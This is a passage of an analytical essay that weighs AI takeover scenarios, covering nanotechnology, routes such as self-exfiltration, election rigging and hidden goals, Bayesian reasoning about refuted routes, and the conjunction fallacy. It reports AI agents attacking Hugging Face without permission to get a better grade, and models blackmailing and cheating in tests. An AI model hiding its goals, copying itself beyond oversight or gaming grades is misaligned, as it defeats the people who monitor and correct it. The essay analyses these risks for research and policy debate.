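Some people who share Yudkowsky's worry have long wanted him to support his argument with something other than nanotechnology. One of them, who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living, wrote *For FAI* (2013), a LessWrong post whose title refers to "friendly AI". The author compares building nanomachines to making any Lego structure by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded, and says that the physics in these stories "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". But the author was fully convinced that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of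 the Earth by "less magical means", such as manipulating people and rigging elections.

Journalists have since made much the same substitution. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the centralisation of power and AIs that improve themselves, but doesn't mention nanotechnology. These dangers are more believable, but they don't do everything that nanomachines did in the original story. An AI that crippled infrastructure or rigged an election would still need people to keep its computers running.

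### Deleting and replacing details

Suppose a security consultant warns a shopkeeper that a thief could pick the lock on the back door and leave no trace. A locksmith then proves that nobody can pick that lock. The thief could still break a window, so the shopkeeper was right to worry about burglary. But breaking a window makes noise and leaves glass on the floor. Only the claim that a burglary would go unnoticed depended on the lock being weak. The shopkeeper now has a reason to buy an alarm that detects breaking glass, which would have been useless against someone picking the lock.

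The same test works on takeover stories. We can remove one detail, or replace it with something weaker, and see which conclusions still follow. The table shows the results for five details and four conclusions. A conclusion marked "survives" doesn't need the detail, but it may still be false.

| Detail | Weaker replacement | Takeover is possible | It comes without warning | It needs no human labour | There is only one chance to get alignment right |
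|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond as the material | Another material | Survives | Survives if the substitute is as easy to make | Survives if the substitute can build computers | Survives |
| Any self-replicating machine | Robots from ordinary factories | Survives | Fails for the preparations, but the attack could still be a surprise | Survives only after people automate industry | Weakened |
| Secrecy | People can see the preparations | Survives if people don't stop it | Fails | Survives | Weakened |
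| Speed | Years instead of days | Survives | Weakened | Survives, but later | Weakened |
| Self-sufficiency | The AI still needs human workers | Survives if the AI can control them | Survives for a coup, but killing everyone would be suicidal | Fails | Weakened |

Diamond is the least important detail, since none of the four conclusions depends on it. Kokotajlo suggested that Yudkowsky could simply say "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", and titotal said this would be a vast improvement because it would state Yudkowsky's belief accurately. But machines made of other materials might be no easier to design. Another commenter in the same discussion explained that stiff materials were supposed to make each step of the assembly work every time. Machines made of softer materials would behave more like living cells, in which steps succeed only some of the time and other machinery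 has to repair and recycle the failures.

Self-replicating machines matter far more, as another LessWrong commenter argued. The commenter thought that the story in which an AI kills everyone with no warning and no signs of preparation depends on nanotechnology being easy, meaning that the AI can get its first tiny factory working without a long series of slow and expensive physical steps. Otherwise the AI would have to keep the supply chain for computers going or build another, and people would probably notice. The commenter didn't conclude from this that civilisation was safe.

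Another reader replied that Yudkowsky often says nanotechnology isn't essential to the argument, and that this seemed obviously true. The reader and the commenter can both be right, because the reader meant the argument that AI is dangerous at all and the commenter meant the claim about sudden death. A third participant wanted to drop the nanotechnology story altogether, but didn't know of any other instant, undetectable takeover scenario that didn't rely on new physics.

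Robots can fill only part of the nanomachines' role. One commenter imagined a future in which homes and factories are full of robots, and an AI secretly hacks many of them and turns them on us all at once. The attack would come without warning, but people would have seen the robots arrive and taken them for ordinary business.

titotal and Kokotajlo had a similar misunderstanding about the order of events. Kokotajlo said he had never assumed that AIs would invent nanotechnology before they took over the world, or that they would do the work in secret, which he agreed would be harder. titotal answered that if AIs can invent it only after they have won, it has no bearing on whether they could use it to win. That is correct, and it counts against Yudkowsky's story. It doesn't count against Kokotajlo's view that AIs could take over and could also build nanotechnology, in either order.

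### Warnings and second chances

The "without warning" column covers whether signs would appear, but people would also have to recognise them and agree on what to do. Paul Christiano, whose own scenario is gradual, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that AI has a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". He doesn't expect a strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a serious risk every year, and says there may never be a "fire alarm". Even with a consensus, he thinks the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way. This is why the table lists a takeover as possible even when it is slow and happens in the open.

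The last column comes from another part of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky thinks people might solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists usually do. But he worries that they have to succeed on "the first critical try", with the first AI that could kill them if they get it wrong.

A takeover that permanently ends human control leaves no second attempt, whether it took a second or a decade. But people could learn from earlier failures. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to help little, because an AI that is safe to test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. According to Kraus, they compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. He objects that they don't make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply separated. If AI improves step by step, people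 may use each generation to help make the next one safe.

With a fast, secret technology such as a nanofactory, an AI could go from harmless to dangerous within days, without anyone seeing the steps in between. If a takeover needs years of visible construction, people get more chances to catch an AI that has gone wrong and to change how they build the next one. For example, people could study what went wrong when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

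But the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on speed, because an AI might behave well for years and turn against people only when it was sure of winning. It would have to hide its goals, which, unlike a factory, don't show up in satellite photographs. So someone can drop nanotechnology from the argument and still believe that there is only one chance, if they have good reason to think that AIs could hide their goals from the people testing them.

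The table removes one detail at a time, but the details aren't independent. An AI whose industry doubles every week can't wait for couriers to deliver its parts, so that speed depends on something like self-replicating machines. Removing all five details leaves an AI that takes years to gain power, does so in full view, and relies on human workers throughout. It might still succeed, but only if people kept cooperating with it or failed to organise against it.

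### Precautions for sudden and gradual takeovers

In a LessWrong discussion of which of these stories to believe, commenters sorted takeovers by speed and proposed a different response to each:

- If an AI could improve itself and become independent within weeks, only a pause in AI development beforehand would help.
- If an AI grew strong over a longer period, perhaps by working with a dictator, the rest of the world could build weapons and controllable AIs of its own. Countries could also agree in advance to ally against any government that was helping a rogue AI.
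- If people slowly became irrelevant, they would need AI assistants they could trust, enough ability of their own to check the assistants' work, and laws that kept property in human hands. One commenter wanted to help people keep up by giving them neural implants.

These responses can conflict. A government that expects a long contest with a dictator's AI has a reason to fund a crash programme to develop its own. But if the first very capable AI could kill everyone within weeks, a crash programme is about the worst thing it could fund.

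Speed also determines how much a partial agreement would achieve. One commenter imagined ten equally powerful blocs, nine of which restrict AI. A rogue AI in the tenth would start with a tenth of the resources it could have had without any restrictions, and would have to double them about 3.3 times to catch up. The commenter estimated that a takeover within ninety days would require doubling in less than a week. The restrictions would delay the AI by about 23 days if each doubling took a week, and by more than three years if each took a year, which is long enough to notice and respond.

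Actual proposals differ in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and, in words Kraus quotes, shut down "any and all" research that could lead to superintelligence. In Scientific American, RAND's Michael Vermeer rejects a shutdown because people care a great deal about the benefits of AI, not because a takeover would be slow. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. But most of these measures would help only against the kinds of attack his team examined, and having fewer nuclear weapons, for example, would not stop an AI from building a nanofactory in a beaker.

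Kraus draws precautions from the Sable story. Better security at AI companies might stop Sable from stealing its own weights, and more care at biology laboratories might stop it from starting a pandemic. Other AIs could read its memories and messages for signs of malice. A defender of the general claim can answer that an AI blocked on one route will take another, but this answer is weaker when many routes share the blocked step. An AI that can't get into a biology laboratory may try something else, whereas both Sable and Gwern's Clippy have to copy themselves onto computers that nobody is watching. Guarding a shared step protects against every route that depends on it, including some that nobody has written down.

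One of the commenters suggested that cheap precautions are worth taking even if they help against only one kind of takeover, while expensive ones require some confidence that the danger they address is realistic. Better security for model weights is fairly cheap. A worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence would be very expensive, and the evidence needed to support it depends on the reason for wanting it. Some supporters fear that everyone might die without warning. They need evidence for a technology that could do this, so their argument depends on nanotechnology. Others think AIs will hide their goals until they can win, which calls for evidence about how AIs behave in training and testing but not about nanotechnology.

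## What one failed route does to the general claim

The test of deleting details showed that someone can learn that one route to takeover would fail and still believe the general claim. It is harder to say whether they should believe it as strongly as before. Commenters on titotal's essay about diamondoid bacteria argued over this at length, mostly using a ship as their example.

### Alice, Bob and the boilers

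One commenter imagined Alice, who warns ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Then Bob, who knows about steel and thermodynamics, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter said that she could still be right, but that people who notice the switch should lower their confidence somewhat, especially if Alice founded a group that warns about the ship.

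A defender of Yudkowsky thought this got Alice wrong, because her theory had always been sabotage and she had brought up the boilers only to answer people who kept asking how anybody could sabotage a ship. In a parody of *AGI Ruin*, the saboteur became MacGyver, the television hero who escapes from trouble with improvised gadgets. The parody's author gave MacGyver a 56.4% chance of sinking the ship and did not change that estimate after reading Bob's long rebuttal.

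An opponent asked the author to suppose that the people who fear MacGyver offer the ten clearest ways he could sink the ship. If all ten proved impossible, that should surely lower anyone's confidence a little, so the failure of one should lower it by a smaller amount. The opponent also imagined that Alice's side had refused to give examples and simply insisted that MacGyver is very good at improvising. Most people would find that less convincing, so losing one example should lower their confidence part of the way to what it would have been with no examples.

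The parody's author answered with a chess analogy. If someone predicts that MacGyver will win from a certain position, plays the moves to demonstrate it, and loses, should that change anyone's mind about MacGyver? The author also argued that nobody can measure a tiny change in a rough guess, and so would report a different number only after a change of at least 0.1 percentage points.

### Putting numbers on it

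A short calculation settles part of this. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone checks the example, that the general claim is true and some route exists. Let *q* be the chance that the illustrated route works if any route does. There are three possibilities:

- The general claim is true and the illustrated route works: *pq*
- The general claim is true, but the illustrated route fails: *p*(1 − *q*)
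- The general claim is false, so the illustrated route fails too: 1 − *p*

A refutation eliminates the first. The other two add up to 1 − *pq*, so the new probability of the general claim is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

The blog post *Absence of Evidence is Evidence of Absence* (2005) gives a more general version of this argument, in reply to Carl Sagan, who said the opposite. That version allows for evidence that can turn up even if the claim is false. A working route can't exist if the general claim is false, because its existence makes the claim true.

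Suppose the general claim has a probability *p* of 60%. If the illustrated route was a long shot, with a *q* of 5%, its failure lowers that probability to 59%. If the route had an even chance of working, its failure lowers the probability to 43%. Refuting ten long shots lowers it to about 47%, because if the general claim is true and the routes work or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

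| Probability before | After one failure, *q* = 5% | After one failure, *q* = 50% | After ten failures, *q* = 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 47.3% |
| 95% | 94.8% | 90.5% | 91.9% |

People who were already nearly certain barely change their estimates, which is one reason these arguments last so long. The formula doesn't help choose the number in the first column.

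Starting from 56.4%, the estimate drops by less than 0.1 points only if *q* is below about 0.4%. The commenter's position is therefore consistent only for someone who thinks that, if MacGyver can sink the ship at all, there is less than one chance in 250 that he could do it with the boilers. That is an odd opinion to hold about one's main example. If *q* is 5%, the estimate should fall by 1.3 points. Nobody's hunches are that exact, and ignoring one such drop does no harm. But after ten such drops the estimate should be about 44%, and someone who had dismissed each one as too small to measure would still be at 56.4%.

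The chess answer is better because a critic who can't see how to make a route work may have missed something that a superintelligence would find, just as a weak player can lose from a winning position. Suppose the critic always rejects routes that don't work, but also rejects half of those that do. A rejection then has the same effect as a perfect refutation of a route with half the *q*. With *p* at 60% and *q* at 50%, the general claim falls to 53% instead of 43%. titotal's investigation is this kind of rejection, since it gives good reasons to doubt diamondoid machines without proving them impossible.

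Two people can also reasonably respond to the same refutation in different ways. Someone who can think of dozens of promising routes will give any one of them a low *q*. A newcomer who has heard only about nanotechnology, and who struggles to imagine anything else beating humanity, will give it a high *q*. So when a critic refutes Yudkowsky's example, he may be right to barely change his mind, but a reader who had relied on that example should become less confident in the general claim.

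### What a success would have been worth

If a route's success would raise confidence in the general claim, its failure must lower it. Take the case where *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%. There is a 30% chance that the route works, which would raise the general claim to 100%, and a 70% chance that it fails, which would lower the claim to 43%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is still 60%. If someone would stay at 60% after a failure, their average becomes 72%. They then expect, on average, to be more confident after the check than they are now, so they should already be more confident.

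Yudkowsky himself named this rule "conservation of expected evidence". In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his early writing, he illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt. If she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Yudkowsky comments that "you can't have it both ways".

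The rule covers the size of the changes as well as their direction. As the reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a small chance of strong evidence on one side has to balance a large chance of weak evidence on the other. With a *q* of 5%, there is a 3% chance that confidence rises from 60% to certainty and a 97% chance that it falls to just under 59%. The drop is small because the route was already expected to fail.

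Defenders can call an example a mere illustration, but they then give up most of its persuasive force. *AGI Ruin* presented the analysis of nanotechnology as enough to establish the general claim. Anyone who became more confident in that claim because of the analysis should become less confident if the analysis turns out to be wrong.

### How people choose their examples

A sensible value for *q* depends on why someone picked the example. If Alice's friends list every method they can think of and start with the most promising, the first one should get a higher *q* than one drawn at random. Its failure should also lower confidence in the other methods on the list, which they had considered less promising.

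But people pick examples for other reasons. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology partly because someone else had already analysed it. He and Soares chose the Sable story because it was "plausible and easy to write", according to the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They set it as early as possible because a later story would have needed more invented technology, though they are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon. They expect the real future to be full of details that would look absurd in fiction, just as a description of social media, globalisation and obesity would have baffled a reader in 1925. They call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". An example chosen this way has a low *q*, so readers shouldn't have treated it as strong support, and its failure shouldn't matter much.

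Some people hold back what they consider their best examples. When the discussion of diamondoid machines turned to engineered bacteria, one commenter said that explaining which kinds could be dangerous would be a serious "infohazard", or information too dangerous to spread. Another jokingly replied that he knew a way to stop any engineered bacteria but couldn't reveal it because it was an infohazard too. If the strongest examples are secret, the failure of the published ones is weaker evidence against the general claim, but a stranger can't gain confidence in the claim from examples that nobody will describe. A third participant suggested letting a sceptic whom both sides trust examine the secret examples in private.

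How much a failed route weakens the general claim also depends on why it failed. Moriarty's group gave up on diamond largely because the tips of their microscopes were so hard to repair, which is no reason to doubt that an AI could start a pandemic or rig an election. If they had given up because no amount of thinking can replace years of experiments, it would also seem less likely that an AI could develop new pathogens or robots.

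A failed example is also evidence about the person who offered it. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. Readers who accept the general claim because they trust his judgement about technology have a reason, not included in the formula, to lower their confidence, though this matters less for readers who have checked the argument themselves.

### The reply that takeover is disjunctive

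When one route is refuted, defenders usually respond that there are many others. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) describes the claim that AI could quickly outperform humans as having "a disjunctive character", because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares, who said that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, sketch three other ways their own story could have begun. Researchers might find a breakthrough in long-term memory or continual learning. Progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching each problem, until it passes the point where AIs working together could push humanity aside.

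A hundred stories would be strong evidence only if someone checked that the takeovers in them would work. A talented writer could probably make a takeover sound plausible even if none were possible. If the chance of producing a convincing story is 95% when the general claim is true and 80% when it is false, hearing one such story should raise a 60% estimate to only 64%. Ninety-nine more from the same writer would mostly be further evidence of the writer's talent, not separate tests of the claim.

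Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios to answer people who ask "But how?" They divide catastrophes in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone into five kinds. In four of them a state, another institution, an individual or an AI intends the killing, and in the fifth nobody does. Because the division covers every case, refuting one story never eliminates a whole kind. The division also doesn't show how probable each kind is.

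In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) tries to vary the assumptions. He thinks focusing on one story makes people overlook others, and he agrees with critics that the usual story has "lots of burdensome details". His scenarios differ in how much power the AI gains, when it turns against people, where its abilities come from, how it gets free and how many AIs there are.

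In the "classic" version, an AI improves itself, escapes, prepares in secret and then strikes. In another, the AI never escapes. Google follows an AI's strategic advice and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop, while code the AI has written quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. Owners might also release an AI on purpose, to make money, to commit crimes, or because they are dying and have nothing to lose. The AI doesn't have to be superintelligent, either. Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that the abilities needed for a catastrophe could appear anywhere between today's narrow systems and superintelligence.

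Sotala's list of scenarios is better than a list of ten kinds of weapon, because an objection to one scenario often doesn't apply to the others. But it covers catastrophes, which he defines as events that kill at least ten million people, and some of these aren't takeovers. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", several AIs attack early because each fears that a stronger rival will act first, and they do terrible damage before people contain them. This scenario could happen even if the general claim were false.

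### Ten routes with one weak point

If ten routes each have an independent 5% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. Now suppose all ten depend on a shared premise, such as the AI being able to prepare unnoticed, and this premise has a 30% chance of being true. If each route has a 5% chance of working when the premise holds and none when it doesn't, the probability that at least one works is 0.3 × 40%, or 12%.

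| Number of routes | Independent, 5% each | With a shared premise that is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 12% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 29.8% |

Adding routes can never take the last column above 30%. (If the 5% already allows for the chance that the premise is false, ten routes give 25% instead of 12%, but the ceiling is the same.) Anyone arguing for a higher figure has to defend the premise or find a route that doesn't need it. Real risks usually have this mixed form. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold or if a third does.

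Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance that AI will ruin the world in our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that people could fail to prevent it in many ways. Governments have to avoid getting in the way, researchers have to solve alignment in time, and companies have to recognise a real solution and use it. He accepts that these are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one is more likely to manage the others. He also says his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

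titotal pointed out in the comments that Soares had left something off the list. His model takes it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat us, and doesn't state this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that humans set a low standard. Evolution never selected people for doing science, and most can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. He added that the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. He called this a strong hint, and admitted that it doesn't prove anything about work that depends on physical data. As a criticism of the model, titotal's point holds. However many ways there are for alignment to go wrong, an AI that goes wrong can take over only if it is able to win.

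### What the routes have in common

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* sets out the defenders' premises one by one. Without a breakthrough in alignment, AIs that can do science and engineering won't value human survival. AIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can. Early AIs that can do science and engineering will be capable enough to do it.

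Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They classify the ways either could be false. Technical barriers might halt progress, or people might decide to stop it. Powerful AIs might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably catch and disable the ones that would. Any one of these "survival stories" would block all the routes at once, while refuting a single weapon would not.

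Taking these together with the obstacles that came up in the individual scenarios, most takeover routes share six premises:

1. People build an AI capable enough to attempt a takeover.
2. Its goals lead it to try.
3. Nobody detects the attempt in time and stops it.
4. The AI can get from its starting position to real physical power, with whatever experiments, equipment and human help that requires.
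5. Other AIs don't defeat it on our behalf.
6. It can keep its hardware running afterwards, using either its own machines or people it controls.

The general claim assumes the first two, since it concerns an AI that is already capable and already hostile or indifferent. If alignment were easy, a takeover would be much less likely, but the general claim could still be true. Only the other four bear on whether it is true.

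Some stories avoid one or more of them. When people hand over power willingly, as in Christiano's scenario, the AI has little to hide. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which AI gradually weakens economies and political institutions until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. This catastrophe doesn't require an AI to defeat humanity. Like some of Sotala's scenarios, it broadens the case for worrying about AI but doesn't make the general claim more likely.

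### The charge that nothing could refute it

In their November 2025 essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The essay is mainly about the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that today's training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory about today's methods should have testable consequences for today's models, and that a theory with none until superintelligence arrives is "functionally unfalsifiable".

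Barnett and colleagues see the same fault in how Yudkowsky and Soares handle evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory with six kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks. They say good behaviour shows little, because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues find the bad behaviour rare and much like human misbehaviour. They compare discounting the good behaviour to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

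This is close to Spee's complaint about the witch trials, but the position isn't necessarily inconsistent. Bad behaviour can be stronger evidence for hidden motives than good behaviour is against them, as long as good behaviour counts as at least weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares call models "noisy sources of evidence", which implies that it does. Barnett and colleagues complain that this evidence never seems to accumulate, even after millions of people have used these models every day.

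One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that many arguments about AI risk are logical and don't rest on experiments. This reader added that the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that critics dismiss experiments that produce it in weaker ones as artificial. Another reader thought alien preferences were a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. The first reader is right that an argument can be valid without an experiment, but its premises may still need one. Logic alone can't establish that a clever AI could do without a laboratory, or that people wouldn't notice it building one.

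A separate LessWrong discussion addressed the difficulty more directly. One participant argued that a claim can be harder to refute than its denial. Events tomorrow could confirm that Jesus will return, but they couldn't refute it. The participant saw the same pattern in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, which implied that an AI could earn money and be charismatic. Those predictions have proved fairly accurate, but nobody would have had to withdraw them if the Claude of 2025 had been charmless. Another participant answered that scientists rarely reject a theory because of one observation. Two theories can be tested against each other if some observation is more likely under one than the other, and each day without the predicted event is slight evidence that it won't happen. The formula for a failed route follows this second argument. No number of refuted routes can disprove the general claim,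 but each one should lower its probability.

RAND's researchers chose a hypothesis that a single conclusive extinction scenario would have refuted. In their report, quoted by The Sociable, they call the greenhouse gas scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, that an AI needn't keep to RAND's three methods, resembles the defence of Alice. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the group adds that number crunching would do little to prove or disprove a takeover. But Vermeer explains in Scientific American that his team chose those three methods because people commonly regard them as threats to human existence. Since they weren't random long shots, RAND's finding that nuclear weapons wouldn't kill everyone should more than slightly lower the estimated chance that AI could cause extinction.

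### Observations that would count

People usually state the general claim in terms of a "sufficiently" capable AI, which makes it almost impossible to refute. If an AI tried to take over and failed, a defender could say that it hadn't been capable enough. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to specify the AI's abilities, its starting position and the time it has, much as Epoch AI does with its billion experts. No AI has taken over so far, but this is hardly evidence either way, since both sides expected that existing systems wouldn't.

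With those details fixed, evidence about the shared premises could count against the claim:

- **Experiments.** More capable AIs might go on needing about as many laboratory experiments as less capable ones to develop a new material or drug. Extra intelligence would then be a poor substitute for equipment.
- **Detection.** Monitors might keep catching AIs that testers have told to hide sabotage, even when the saboteurs are far more capable than the monitors.
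- **Defence.** In large exercises, people working with slightly weaker AIs might keep beating the attackers, with no sign of their lead shrinking as both sides improve.
- **Self-sufficiency.** Chip factories and power grids might still depend on skilled people after years of serious attempts to automate them.

All of these could turn out the other way, and one already partly has. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face organised without permission, which makes the premises about detection and about AIs policing one another easier to believe. Barnett and colleagues can fairly reply that the agents wanted a better grade, and that this sort of cheating was among the risks Barnett and colleagues had named as most plausible.

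Tests like these would be far more informative than another argument about diamond. Suppose the defenders would win a well-designed exercise 80% of the time if the general claim were false and 50% of the time if it were true. A single win by the defenders would lower a 60% estimate that the claim is true to 48%, almost as much as refuting ten long-shot routes would.

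## Why added detail makes a story feel more likely

Each of those calculations starts with someone's estimate, such as the chance that a particular route would work. People estimate this badly when the route is told as a story, because they tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems that tempt people into this error.

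### Linda the bank teller

The most famous of these problems describes a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The reader then ranks eight statements about her by probability. One is that she is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

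Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one. But 89% of students with no training in statistics ranked it as more probable. So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice the overlap between the two statements. When people didn't, the researchers tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations" to help them see it.

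| Version of the problem | People | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 | 89% |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82% |
| Choose between a logical argument and one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist | 58 | 65% |
| Rate the statements, with the shorter one reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
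| Choose which statement to bet on, for a $10 prize | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement, for graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Some people might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. The reworded version excludes that reading with the phrase "whether or not", and most people still made the error. They generally accepted the rule in the abstract but didn't treat it as decisive. One conceded the point afterwards and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

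Expertise in the subject didn't help either. Doctors considered a patient with a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely causes partial paralysis. In problems of this type, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. Nearly all the doctors the researchers asked said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

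These rates don't measure how often people make the error in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it. When they left out Linda's description and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the answer right.

### The forecasters and Poland

Tversky and Kahneman tested how people judge future events, which are also the subject of takeover scenarios. In July 1982, they gave the test to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Poland was under martial law, so an invasion was easy to imagine.

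The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.) The story with an extra event seemed more than three times as likely. Students made the same error about a flood that would drown more than a thousand people in North America. They gave it a 2.2% chance, but they gave a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake a 3.1% chance.

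Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, nobody can have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion. But the longer statement also raised a possibility that readers of the shorter one may not have considered. A forecaster who had forgotten about Poland could sensibly raise the estimate for a suspension when reminded of it. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether readers of the longer statement were too credulous or readers of the shorter one failed to imagine an invasion.

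### Fit and probability

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people make this error by answering an easier question. They judge how well something fits instead of how probable it is. Linda doesn't seem like a bank teller, but she seems a bit more like a feminist bank teller. One group of students ranked the statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical member of each category. Their average ranking was almost identical to the rankings by probability (a correlation of 0.98).

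A detail can make a story feel more likely by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr F., whom a health survey had picked at random, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The researchers then changed the question so that Mr F. had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. Age no longer explained the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

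Adding a motive has the same effect. Another problem described a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling. In one group, 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. A second group read that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked this above drug addiction. The motive makes the statement less probable because it rules out killings from anger, jealousy or self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises people's estimates when it is reasonable and fairly likely, but they would not have thought of it themselves.

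They also suggest that people confuse the probability that two events both happen with the probability that one happens given the other. Suppose a Soviet invasion of Poland had a 2% chance of happening and would have led to a suspension of relations one time in five. The chance of both is 0.4%. But people more naturally ask what would follow an invasion, and someone with "one in five" in mind will probably overestimate the chance of both.

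Readers can easily make this mistake with the nanotechnology story. Most would agree that an AI with a working nanofactory could defeat us, and the probability of defeat given a nanofactory may well be close to 100%. But the probability of the whole story also depends on how likely the AI is to get a nanofactory, which chemists dispute.

### What people mean by "probable"

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people are more sensible than these experiments suggest. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he says that most such "errors" don't violate probability theory, and that researchers have ignored the difference between a single case and a relative frequency.

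Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, attribute people's answers about Linda to the word "probable", which in everyday speech can also mean plausible or credible. Readers don't need the description of Linda to apply the mathematical rule, but whoever wrote the description presumably wants it used. So people may assume they are being asked which statement makes more sense given that description.

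To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the usual error. The students then had to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke poor German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who made the error gave no mathematical explanation.

The error almost disappeared when students were asked about numbers of people. Given 200 women who fitted the description, they estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and feminists. None of 20 students made the error in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When Linda was picked at random from the 200 women and students estimated probabilities instead, 16 of 24 made the error.

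The word can't be the whole explanation, though, because the bet on Linda didn't mention probability and 56% still chose the worse bet. Tversky and Kahneman also had students choose a sequence of colours and offered them $25 if it came up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, although the shorter sequence comes up whenever the longer one does. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that people may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens rather than on their order.

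Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman ran the next experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They asked students to estimate how many of 100 women like Linda would belong to a category (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Each student judged either bank tellers or a combination such as "bank tellers and feminists", but not both. Hertwig suspected that this phrase could mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list, so they also tried clearer wordings.

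| What else the student judged | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | A clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated category | 25 | 40 | 35 ("who are") |
| Nothing | 21 | 30 | 23 ("who are") |
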